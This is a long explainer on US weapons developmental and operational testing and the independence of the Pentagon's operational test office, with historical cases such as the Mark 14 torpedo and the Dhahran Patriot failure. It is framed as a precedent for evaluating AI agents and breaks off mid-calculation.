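# Developmental and operational testing of weapons as a precedent for evaluating AI agents

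## What are developmental and operational testing?

Developmental testing and operational testing are the two main ways the US military tries out a new weapon before buying it in quantity. In developmental testing, the engineers building the weapon and the government testers working alongside them look for faults and check the parts and the whole weapon against technical specifications. In operational testing, a separate government organisation gives the weapon to ordinary troops, sends them on realistic missions against a mock enemy, and judges whether they can fight with it. The distinction is now relevant to AI agents because developers assemble them from a model, tools, memory and sometimes other agents. Testing the model alone, or the agent in a laboratory, does not establish how the whole agent will behave in use.

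The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon, piece of equipment or munition, or of a "key component" of one. The test is meant to determine whether the item is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also covers evaluating the results. Under a later chapter of the Code, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not count as the operational test required before full production.

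Contractors and the government do developmental testing to get feedback on a system's design and combat capabilities before initial production or deployment. This description comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

"Effective" and "suitable" have technical meanings here. The current definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), better known as DoDI 5000.98, the general instruction on operational testing that took effect on 9 December 2024. (The Trump administration has styled the department the Department of War since September 2025.) Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so a superb weapon that slows a platoon down can still do badly. It also depends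 on the setting, in which an enemy is interfering, other people's equipment is crowding the radio spectrum, and regulations limit which airspace and frequencies the unit may use.

Suitability is the degree to which troops can put a system into field use and keep it there. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, transport, training, manuals, and whether the system works with the equipment around it. An older National Academies glossary refers only to a system being "placed satisfactorily in field use"; the department's definition adds "and sustained". An anti-tank missile that hits nine tanks in ten, but whose batteries go flat after two days in the back of a vehicle, could be effective but unsuitable.

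### How the two differ

| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults, check technical requirements, improve the design | Judge effectiveness and suitability for combat |
| Test article | Anything from one component to the complete system, prototypes included | For the main test, a system that matches the production version, plus everything needed to use and support it |
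| Users | Mostly engineers and professional testers | Trained but typical troops, including those who maintain the system |
| Environment | Often controlled, so that testers can vary one condition at a time | The field, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage |
| Opponent | Targets and threat simulators that exercise a specification | Realistic threats and countermeasures, or accredited stand-ins |
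| Contractor | Runs many of the tests | Stays out, except in jobs its staff will also do in war |
| Who judges | The programme manager, with the help of a chief developmental tester | The service's operational test agency and, for major programmes, the Pentagon's test office |
| What the result decides | Design changes, and whether the system is ready for the next stage | What decision-makers know when they choose whether to buy in quantity |

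Developmental testing covers complete systems as well as parts, so the common summary that it tests the parts and operational testing tests the whole is too simple. A complete missile fired on a government range by professional testers, for example, is still in developmental testing. Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a page from the Pentagon's school for people who buy weapons, gives a sequence in which a programme completes the system design, develops the system, and then does its developmental testing. The testing should expose integration problems early, and for some systems it should push the design past its normal operating limits.

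Operational testing does not always require a whole new weapon. The statute includes the words "key component", so an operational test could cover, for example, a new seeker on an old missile. But the Department of Defense's definition requires testers to examine such components as integrated with other systems, under combat conditions and with typical users, so testing a seeker in a laboratory would not qualify.

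Developmental and operational testers try to answer different questions under different conditions. The Defense Acquisition University page describes two evaluation plans for one programme. The chief developmental tester links test data to technical requirements, such as whether a missile's seeker locks on at 2,500 metres. A representative of the operational testers links data to operational issues, which for the same missile might include whether a platoon can stop a tank attack at night.

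One firing can provide data for both the developmental and operational test plans. Testers call this integrated testing, and the Department of Defense wants as much of it as possible because redesign is cheaper early on. As a safeguard, the operational testers must set criteria in advance for accepting developmental data, and must re-examine data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected their validity. Integrated testing can shrink the final operational test but cannot replace it.

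### The testers and their documents

Each military department has an operational test agency, which the Department of Defense defines as independent and reporting directly to the head of its service. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, a Navy news item from June 2026, describes it as the service's only independent command for operational testing. The Air Force has separate centres for developmental and operational testing.

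In the Army, by contrast, one body, the Army Test and Evaluation Command, manages both kinds of test, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*. Within it, an Operational Test Command conducts most of the field tests and an independent Army Evaluation Center writes the evaluations. The guide is about a decade old and some of the offices it describes have since changed, but the arrangement shows that testing can be independent of the developer without a separate headquarters for each kind of test.

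The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (below, the test office), which Congress created in 1983, sits above the services. It approves operational test plans for major programmes, analyses the results itself and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By law, the director may give advice on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing instead.

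The test and evaluation master plan coordinates all this. The chief developmental tester's working group, which includes operational testers, users and intelligence specialists, drafts it. For each phase of testing, the plan sets objectives, measures, and criteria for starting and finishing. It also lists the test articles, ranges, targets and funding. A table called the integrated decision support key matches each coming decision with the information that decision-makers will need by then. This is bureaucratic, but it forces people to say what evidence they want before they see the results. Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the director has approved the plans, including the funding, in writing.

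The test then needs something to test, and here the law has to solve an awkward problem. Testers should examine the weapon that troops will receive, yet that weapon does not exist until a factory starts making it. The answer is low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code, this is the smallest production run that will supply articles for the operational test, set up an initial production base and allow an orderly increase in output afterwards. If the planned run exceeds 10 percent of the total purchase, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress the reasons. (Ships and satellites follow a different rule.)

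Articles from that run, or others built to match it, are called "production-representative". In practice, they are made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the factory will use at full rate, and they come with the intended production software and checked drafts of the maintenance manuals. A prototype that the contractor's best technicians built by hand would not qualify, even if it looked identical.

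These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, as GAO noted in its 2025 report. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy and manuals and to plan more combined developmental and operational testing. According to GAO, the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its test policies by the end of the year, with the Army and Navy following by the end of 2027. GAO also found in June 2026 that large staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The statute looks more stable. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the law updated in April 2026, summarises operational testing in much the same terms as before.

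### One missile, from bench to production

Suppose the Army wants a new heat-seeking anti-tank missile, the Marten, that a soldier can carry and that has a range of 2,500 metres. The Army plans to buy 10,000, enough to make the Marten a major programme. The missile and all its numbers are invented.

In **bench tests**, the contractor's engineers test parts of the missile separately. They point the seeker at a heated plate that imitates a tank's engine deck and measure when it locks on. They bolt the rocket motor to a stand, chill it to minus 30 degrees and light it. These tests are cheap, the engineers can repeat them hundreds of times, and when something fails they usually know which part to blame. But the tests don't show how the parts affect each other. The motor and the seeker may both meet their specifications, yet the missile may still perform badly if the motor's vibration blurs the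 seeker's picture.

**Contractor firings.** The engineers now test the integrated system by launching complete missiles. They discover the vibration and add a damper. The contractor, who wants the production contract, chose the test conditions. The missiles fly from a fixed stand towards a parked hull on clear mornings, and the people launching them have worked on the design for years. A run of hits shows that the Marten can work, but it is little evidence of how often it will work for anyone else.

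**Government developmental tests.** Army testers now fire 60 missiles at various ranges and temperatures, some at moving targets and some through smoke. They also drop launchers on concrete and leave them in salt spray. Fifty-four of the missiles hit, and because the testers varied the conditions on purpose, they can see that most of the misses came at long range in the cold. This is the best stage for finding the limits of a weapon's performance, but the shooters are rested specialists who know a target is about to appear.

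The operational testers don't have to wait for this to finish. They can observe the firings and run an operational assessment, which is an early trial with soldiers and pre-production missiles. The trial might show that the sight is hard to use with gloves on, while there is still time to redesign it. The results can inform the decision to begin low-rate production, but the Marten will still need its full operational test.

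**Low-rate production and the readiness review.** The factory builds 400 missiles, well under the 1,000 at which the Secretary would have to explain the quantity. Tests on these can reveal faults that no prototype had, such as a badly soldered joint from a new assembly line. Officials then hold a readiness review, where they go through the developmental results, the unresolved technical risks, the safety certifications and the entrance criteria in the master plan. The review relies on existing information about the missile, and its purpose is to avoid sending a company of infantry into the field to rediscover a fault that the engineers already know about.

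**The initial operational test.** The infantry company trains on the Marten from the draft manuals, then uses it in two weeks of day and night missions against an opposing force with tanks, smoke and jammers. The soldiers carry and store the missiles, request more and repair the launchers. The contractor's engineers stay away, except to do any support jobs the Army plans to have them do in war. In most engagements the soldiers fire simulated shots. They also fire 20 live missiles, the number set by the director, and 17 hit.

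Operational testing reveals problems that earlier stages weren't designed to find. With an anti-tank missile, for example, tired soldiers might skip a step in the launch sequence, or burning vehicles might draw the seeker away from intact ones. Platoon leaders might hold their fire because the launch flash would give away their position, so a missile with a good hit rate would stop fewer tanks than the engineers expected.

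The operational test also has weaknesses. Seventeen hits in 20 shots is 85 percent, but with so few shots the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent, so the missile could be disappointing or excellent. When a live shot misses, the testers may struggle to tell whether the smoke, the seeker or a mistake by the soldier caused it, because all of them were present at once. The opposing force is only the Army's best imitation of an enemy. A two-week field test also cannot show how the motor will work after ten years in a depot. Bench tests and developmental firings handle some of these questions better, so nobody proposes to drop them.

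**The full-rate production decision.** The Army's test agency reports its results, and the director analyses the data separately. The director's report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the missile is effective and suitable for combat. (A separate live-fire programme tests what the warhead does to a real tank.) The director sends the same report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress. The department may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until they have all received it.

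The statute requires the department to wait for the report, but the report does not have to be favourable. If the director finds the Marten effective but unsuitable, the department can fix the batteries before ordering the other 9,600 missiles, or it can order them anyway and answer to Congress for the choice. The department may also need follow-on operational tests after the production decision if the missile gets a new seeker, an enemy adopts a new kind of armour, or there are signs of declining performance in service. It may also need them to check that the repaired batteries now last.

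## Why are operational testers independent, and is the delay worth it?

The people building the Marten all want it to pass its operational test. The contractor makes most of its money after the full-rate production decision. The Army's programme manager wants a missile that works, but also has a budget and a deadline that a bad result would threaten. The test can go wrong without anyone falsifying anything. The programme manager could schedule it for a dry month, ask for an unusually good infantry company, or argue that a launcher shouldn't count as a failure if it broke when a soldier dropped it. Each choice is defensible, but together they could make a mediocre missile look good.

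Congress created the test office in 1983 after reports that acquisition officials had conflicts of interest in overseeing operational tests. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), those conflicts had led to inadequate testing, and the services had fielded new systems that performed poorly.

Each service's operational test agency deals with part of the problem, because its testers don't work for the programme manager. But the agency reports to the head of the service, and a service may want a new weapon as much as the programme manager does. Its generals may have told Congress that they need it. The test office is therefore one level higher, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, outside the chain of command of the people who develop and test the weapon.

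In 1987 Congress added the rule that bars the director from taking responsibility for developmental testing. A director who had helped choose the engineers' tests might later be reluctant to call them inadequate. But in 1990 GAO found that the director still influenced the kinds of developmental test equipment that the services used, and concluded that this put the director's independence at risk.

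### What makes the test office independent

The office's independence has several parts, and it could lose one while keeping the others.

The President appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. The 2017 text of the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to choose the director without regard to political party. The President can remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The U.S. Code also makes the director and staff independent of all officials responsible for acquisition, so those officials have no right to soften a negative finding before it reaches the Secretary.

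The office's everyday power comes from approving test plans. GAO concluded in 1997 that the services cooperated mainly because they needed the office's approval for every master plan and operational test plan. These plans set how many missiles the soldiers will fire, what kind of enemy they will face and what will count as a failure, so a tester who gets involved only when the results come in cannot influence those decisions.

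The director also needs access to tests and records. Under the U.S. Code as of 2011, the director could send observers to the test and its preparations, and could see any department records the work required. This access is useful when something breaks. In trials of an improved radar for the AWACS surveillance aircraft, the test office reviewed a major radar failure and found an error in the technical path the Air Force had described.

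Keeping contractors out of a test includes keeping them from handling the data. The AWACS trials relied on the contractor's system for extracting data, so the company could have controlled the results without touching the radar. The test office insisted that the Air Force train its own people to run that system.

Money is the weakest part of the arrangement. The director reviews the department's budgets for operational testing and makes recommendations to the Secretary, according to the U.S. Code, but the Secretary can shrink the director's office. Between fiscal 1990 and fiscal 1997, its authorised staff fell from 48 to 41, while the number of programmes it oversaw rose from 186 to 219. Its 1997 funding for overseeing operational tests was $11.4 million, or about $52,000 per programme. The office cost little to run, and when the services complained to GAO about expense, they meant the additional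 tests it wanted them to run.

Finally, the director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so a Secretary who has backed a weapon for years cannot keep a bad verdict from the committees that fund it. The services may get to reply. Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*, a page on a contracting website, describes how Congress amended the rules for the office's annual report in the fiscal 2020 defence act. The Senate's version had the director invite comments from the services but allowed publication without them if they came late. The House's version concerned when the duty to produce the report would expire. In 2026 the Pentagon ended much of the office's reporting to the public but kept its reporting to Congress.

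The services' own testers valued having an independent test office above them. They told GAO that its separate support made it easier to take positions that acquisition officials disliked. The commander of the Air Force's operational testers criticised the office's handling of several major weapons, but still said that its potential to report to Congress benefited the services.

### What the test office cannot do

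The test office cannot block production. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires a major programme to complete its initial operational test before full-rate production, but not to pass it. In 1997 GAO named three systems that the department had approved for full-rate production although the test office's director had not found any of them both effective and suitable: the M1A2 tank, the C-17 transport aircraft and the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft.

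The M1A2 tank is an example of what the office can achieve without a veto. In its initial operational test in 1993, the tank missed its reliability threshold, went through too many batteries and used 15 percent more fuel. Its turret moved without a command, its heavy machine gun sometimes fired by accident, and its hot surfaces burned people. The Army's testers still judged the tank suitable, and the department approved production in 1994 even though the director had judged it unsuitable.

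The director then persuaded the Secretary of Defense to require follow-on testing, which the Army considered unnecessary. In 1995 the modified tanks again lost power and moved their turrets without a command, so the Army suspended the test and changed the design again. Testing resumed in July 1996, about three years after the first test, and the problems did not recur. The office got this follow-on testing only because the Secretary agreed with it.

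The services also disputed whether the office had the right to approve plans for follow-on tests. They argued that these tests were usually narrower than the initial one, and that the law let the director monitor them but not necessarily approve them. The Air Force sent the office its follow-on plans for the C-17 and Joint STARS too late for a proper review, and did not expect to wait for approval. Congress could receive a detailed report on a weapon's faults before production but no comparable report on whether the repairs had worked, because the director did not have to provide one.

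GAO recommended that the director approve follow-on plans for unresolved problems and report the results. The Pentagon partly agreed but said a separate report for every system was unwarranted because the results would appear in the next annual report.

### GAO's 13 programmes

The M1A2 and C-17 cases come from a study that GAO conducted between June 1996 and March 1997 to find out what effect the test office, which has no veto, was having. GAO chose 13 Army, Navy and Air Force weapon programmes, at stages from early assessment to full production. It gave structured questionnaires to 12 officials in the test office and 27 in the services' operational test agencies, interviewed the agencies' commanders, and checked their answers against test plans and other records where it could.

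GAO sorted the office's effects into five kinds. Most programmes showed more than one.

| What the test office changed | Programmes, out of 13 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | 8 | The Navy planned to test the LPD-17 assault ship by steaming at sea and operating some landing craft. The office added a full-scale assault with aircraft, troops and ground equipment. |
| More realistic tests | 9 | Typical aircrews tested the AWACS radar, in place of people who had flown in its engineering and developmental tests. |
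| Better data or analysis | 7 | The Army tested the M1A2 against the older M1A1, to see whether its new command equipment helped crews to move and coordinate. |
| A different conclusion from the service's | 5 | After the same tests of an anti-tank cluster munition, the Air Force called it "suitable and effective for combat" and the office called it only potentially so. |
| Follow-on tests | 6 | The F-22 fighter's master plan gained tests of two capabilities that would not be ready for the initial operational test. |

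GAO concluded that oversight "increased the probability that testing would be more realistic and more thorough". The oversight office had consistently asked for more testing before production, while the services had asked for less and accepted more risk. Nobody proposed abolishing operational tests, and most of the arguments were over how much to test, when to test, and how to analyse the data.

The study is good evidence that the office could change tests, but it cannot show how often the office did. GAO included only programmes that both the test office and the service's lead test agency said the office had affected, so it was bound to find an effect in all 13. The office was overseeing about 200 programmes at the time, and for many of the others it may have done little beyond signing the plans.

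GAO also had no comparison group of similar weapons tested without the office's involvement, so it could not say which of the additional tests the services would have run anyway. It could also have missed some of the office's influence. If the Navy writes a tougher plan because it expects the director to reject a weak one, the office has improved the test, but there is no disagreement for GAO to find. GAO acknowledged that it could not measure this deterrent effect.

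Some effects in the table are also stronger evidence than others. Some of the added tests exposed specific faults, including one that kept Javelin missiles stuck in their launch tubes, so those tests probably made a difference. Other effects were only plans in 1997. The F-22's initial operational test, for example, was five years away. GAO was also not a neutral party, since it had testified against a Pentagon proposal to weaken the office in 1994.

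GAO also said its methods could not establish whether the office was cost-effective or whether the additional data justified the time and money, so the study does not resolve the services' main complaint.

### Does testing cause the delay?

Complaints that operational testing is slow and badly timed are nearly as old as the test office. In 1986 the Packard Commission, a presidential commission on defence management, found that developmental and operational testing were "too divorced" and that operational testing came too late. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law accused the office of unnecessary oversight and of demanding too much detail in reports. The panel also thought the office gave the services too little discretion and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The Pentagon proposed changes in 1994, but Congress did not adopt them. In 1995 the Secretary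 of Defense instead told the department to involve operational testers earlier and to combine tests where possible.

Some of these drawbacks are real. A field test ties up soldiers, ranges and aircraft, and an operational test may repeat work developmental testers have already done. If the operational testers arrive late, they may find a fault after the contractor has finished the design and bought the factory tools, when it is much more expensive to fix than it would have been two years earlier.

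The Marten illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose the director wants a second field test, in winter, before full production. The test costs $12 million, and the three-month delay costs another $18 million in idle factory time. If the missile has a serious fault that appears only in the cold, repairing the other 9,600 missiles after production would cost $20,000 each, or $192 million. Changing the design before production would cost $12 million. Including the delay, the test therefore costs $30 million and saves $180 million if it finds the fault. On cost alone, it is worth running if the chance of finding such a fault is above one in six.

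The director and the programme manager might accept all these (invented) prices and still disagree about the test, because the programme manager puts the chance of a fault at one in 20 and the director puts it at one in three. They might also disagree about things the calculation leaves out. Soldiers must keep using the old missile during the wait, which matters a great deal if a war starts. But if the war starts after a production run of faulty missiles, the soldiers may have nothing better to use.

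Programme officials often attribute delays to problems discovered in testing. In its December 2025 report, GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because programmes begin with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and the tests reveal that those assumptions were wrong. Cancelling the tests would leave the weapon's faults in place. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver an initial capability, up from about 10 years for the 82 programmes it examined in 2019. These averages don't separate time spent waiting for testers from time spent repairing what the testers found, so they give little support to either side of the argument over whether testing causes delay.

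Rushing into operational testing to save time can also waste a test, because the programme may have to run it again. In 1996 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 15 systems in operational testing and found that four had not been ready for it. Tests had often started on a scheduled date regardless of the state of the weapon.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) concludes instead that the Defense Department ties testing too closely to the purchase of individual weapons. Congress had asked the board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, to look for duplicated work and other activities that slowed testing. Much of what people learn about a weapon's performance comes after formal testing, when units train with it and use it. The board therefore recommended continuous testing that extends into training and operations, along with better test facilities and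 a trained workforce. It also recommended that the department refine the roles of its oversight offices.

GAO made 13 similar recommendations in December 2025, after comparing the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that develop complicated products quickly. It said the policies should require programmes to involve testers when first choosing an acquisition strategy, and to test in repeated rounds while the design can still change. It also said that testers should have access to the contractor's digital twin, a detailed computer model of the weapon, and that users should give feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO found that the policies for buying software and for urgent purchases already contained some of these practices, but that the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons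 spending largely did not.

Integrated testing is an attractive answer to the complaint that testers come in too late, and the test office had sometimes pushed for earlier tests. For example, after the office and others worried about the blast of air beneath the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the programme moved its tests of that blast from 1999 to 1997.

In 1997, though, GAO warned that combining the two kinds of testing might weaken independent oversight. The director has no direct control over a contractor's trials, so if data from those trials replace a field test, the director must judge the weapon on evidence collected in a way someone else chose. For example, the director and the Army disagreed about the Javelin's reliability partly because the director had rejected unrealistic data from before its operational test. Early involvement can also make it harder for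 testers to disagree. One of the office's staff told GAO of being the only dissenter in a meeting where 30 people were trying to reach a consensus.

The department's safeguards on integrated testing address part of this worry, since operational testers still choose which developmental data to accept and run the final field test. But joining a programme early takes more of their time. Staff told GAO in 1997 that they already had too many planning meetings to attend, and a department that wants testers involved from the start will probably need more testers.

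### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not legally required. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the justification was cost savings and that the office's budget fell by nearly 80 percent.

Press accounts of the staff cuts differ. Military Times reports a 74 percent cut, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that the staff fell from 126 to 30. GAO's June 2026 report lists the office's authorised civilian posts, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office therefore lost 66 percent of its civilian posts at first, and about a quarter of the lost posts had been restored by January. GAO's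 figures exclude military staff, which may partly explain why the press's starting number is larger.

The recovery was uneven. The land weapons team, which would oversee something like the Marten, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. The space and strategic weapons team fell from 14 to three, then rose to nine, and the cyber team fell from ten to five, then rose to nine.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, so the workload per person grew less than the staff cuts alone suggest. The office had about four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the order and more than five in 1997. The comparison is rough because the office's duties have changed and the 1997 figure leaves out the staff who oversaw live-fire tests.

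A simple ratio also doesn't measure the loss of expertise. Staff responsible for individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and it had less space for classified work. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes.

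The office is often redundant in one sense, because its staff analyse tests that a service agency has already run and analysed. But the 1997 study found five programmes in which the two sets of analysts reached different conclusions, including about safety problems with the M1A2. A second analysis will look like duplication whenever it agrees with the first. Because GAO chose its cases, they can't show how often a second analysis is worthwhile.

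The staff also told GAO they feared that the services could avoid some operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying prototypes and weapons that can be fielded quickly. The department increasingly buys weapons this way. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee such programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. As of June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

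The acquisition overhaul of November 2025 came on top of these cuts. In his memorandum, Hegseth called for modern test facilities and a more adaptable approach to testing, which fits the advice of GAO and the Defense Science Board. He also called for less oversight, which GAO had not recommended. GAO had sent its draft to the department several months before the memorandum appeared, so it did not assess whether the new policy would solve the problems it had found.

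### The withdrawal of the public reports

On 30 July 2026 the test office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card the Pentagon issues after an FBI background check. According to The Straits Times, the Pentagon explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

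Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the change "a dangerous reversal". At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren that the office's reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation. They argued that public reports help ensure the department fixes serious faults before those faults injure or kill service members. Military Times reports that the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress.

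The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in principle. A report that a radar struggles in heavy rain may be harmless alone but more useful to an enemy who can combine it with many other details. Withdrawing old reports gives limited protection, though, because anyone could have copied them over the previous 25 years. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, has put an archive of the annual reports and oversight lists online. The case for withholding future reports is stronger, but the department could remove the most sensitive details and publish the rest.

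Officials had taken the annual reports off the website before, for a short time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations. In 2026, before the annual reports were withdrawn, defence officials also blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years.

Congressional committees still get the test office's reports directly, but the public has lost one of its main sources of unclassified information about major weapons. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was "suspicious" for officials to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. He said projects such as the planned Golden Dome missile defence system need more scrutiny. He offered no evidence that officials cut the office because of the planned spending.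 But without the reports, outsiders will find it harder to check official claims about whether Golden Dome works.

Congress could reverse some of these changes in the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate committee's version, posted on the legislation-tracking website Bill Sponsor, has a section on improving an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes.

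Neither version had become law by 17 November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that day that the Senate had not taken up its bill after a procedural vote failed in July, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a final version before 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and the new Democratic majorities in both houses will have to start again.

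## Why do systems that pass development tests fail in the field?

The arguments over the test office's size and powers matter only if field conditions reveal problems that engineers miss. They do, though not always for the reasons people give. Each of the six American weapons below looked ready, or nearly ready, to somebody before a war or a field test exposed a serious problem. A cheap bench test would have found some of these problems years earlier, but no test of the weapon by itself would have found the others.

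### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to sense a ship's steel and fire the warhead beneath the keel, where the hull was weakest. It also had a contact exploder for direct hits. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed the torpedo in the 1930s and also certified it for combat.

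Newport's testers tried not to lose the torpedo or damage the target. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to a history from the Naval Submarine League. The testers therefore replaced the warhead with a water-filled exercise head that emptied at the end of the run so the torpedo would float. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* adds that they set the torpedo to run deep so it would pass under the target ship.

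Testers replaced the magnetic sensor with a camera pointing upwards (Cox 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). They counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. The magnetic exploder had only two live tests before the war, both in 1926, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. One sank an old submarine and the other did nothing.

The failures began within weeks of Pearl Harbor. On 24 December 1941 the captain of the *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit none. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, blamed the captains.

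The first fault discovered in the Mark 14 torpedo was that it ran too deep. The torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, which in still water depends only on depth. But when a torpedo moves, the water flowing past it lowers the pressure on parts of its body, including the spot near the tail where the Mark 14's sensor sat. The depth gear therefore reacted as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down.

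Newport's depth recorder should have revealed this. But the recorder also measured water pressure, and it sat at a point in the test head where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so it agreed with the depth gear even though both were wrong. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water wouldn't have revealed the error, which appeared only when the torpedo moved. The error also grew with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The live warhead was heavier than the exercise head, which made the torpedo run deeper still.

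In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had a submarine fire torpedoes at a fishing net in an Australian bay. The torpedoes made holes in the net about 11 feet below the depth they were set to run at. By then, according to Cox, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes. The Bureau disputed Lockwood's method and did not confirm a ten-foot error until August.

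Captains then set their torpedoes to run shallower, and the number of premature explosions and duds rose. The magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field near a ship. It worked best at high latitudes, where the field is steep, and less well towards the magnetic equator, where the field is nearly horizontal. An exploder that worked off Rhode Island could therefore fail in the tropics. On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic exploder.

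That left the contact exploder, which also had a fault. The same mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, a square hit almost doubled the forces on it and bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, which then missed the percussion caps. Glancing hits were gentler, so they set off the warhead more often than the square hits captains aimed for.

Lockwood's command fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and took one of the duds apart. It then dropped ten dummy warheads, fitted with exploders, 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven failed, according to another Naval Submarine League article. The warheads would have landed at about 45 knots, close to the speed of a real hit. By the end of September 1943, submarines were leaving Pearl Harbor with a modified firing mechanism.

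Finding all three faults took almost two years because they made one another harder to detect. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep often passed under the hull, so the contact exploder had fewer chances to fail. If a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, the cause could have been the depth gear, the magnetic exploder or the captain's aim.

As a simplified example, if each of the three faults independently ruined half the shots, one shot in eight would succeed. Repairing the depth gear would raise that to one in four, so captains would still report three shots in four failing. A sceptic at the Bureau could take this as evidence that the repair had hardly mattered.

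Better developmental testing, with a net, a steel plate and some live shots in tropical water, would have caught all three faults. The Submarine Review article partly defends the Bureau on the grounds that it developed much better exploders later in the war. That is a reasonable defence of the Bureau's wartime work, but the article's count of two live tests makes the pre-war testing look worse.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

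The Army designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour in Europe. It expected crews to move the system often to avoid detection and to run it for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army put Patriot batteries in mostly permanent positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

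On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the computer had the time wrong, the range gate would be in the wrong place and the radar would not process the missile's signal.

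The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 is an endless fraction in binary, just as one third is in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The mathematics is set out by Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Over 100 hours this adds up as follows:

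- The error in each tick is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- There are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks in 100 hours.
- The total error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds.

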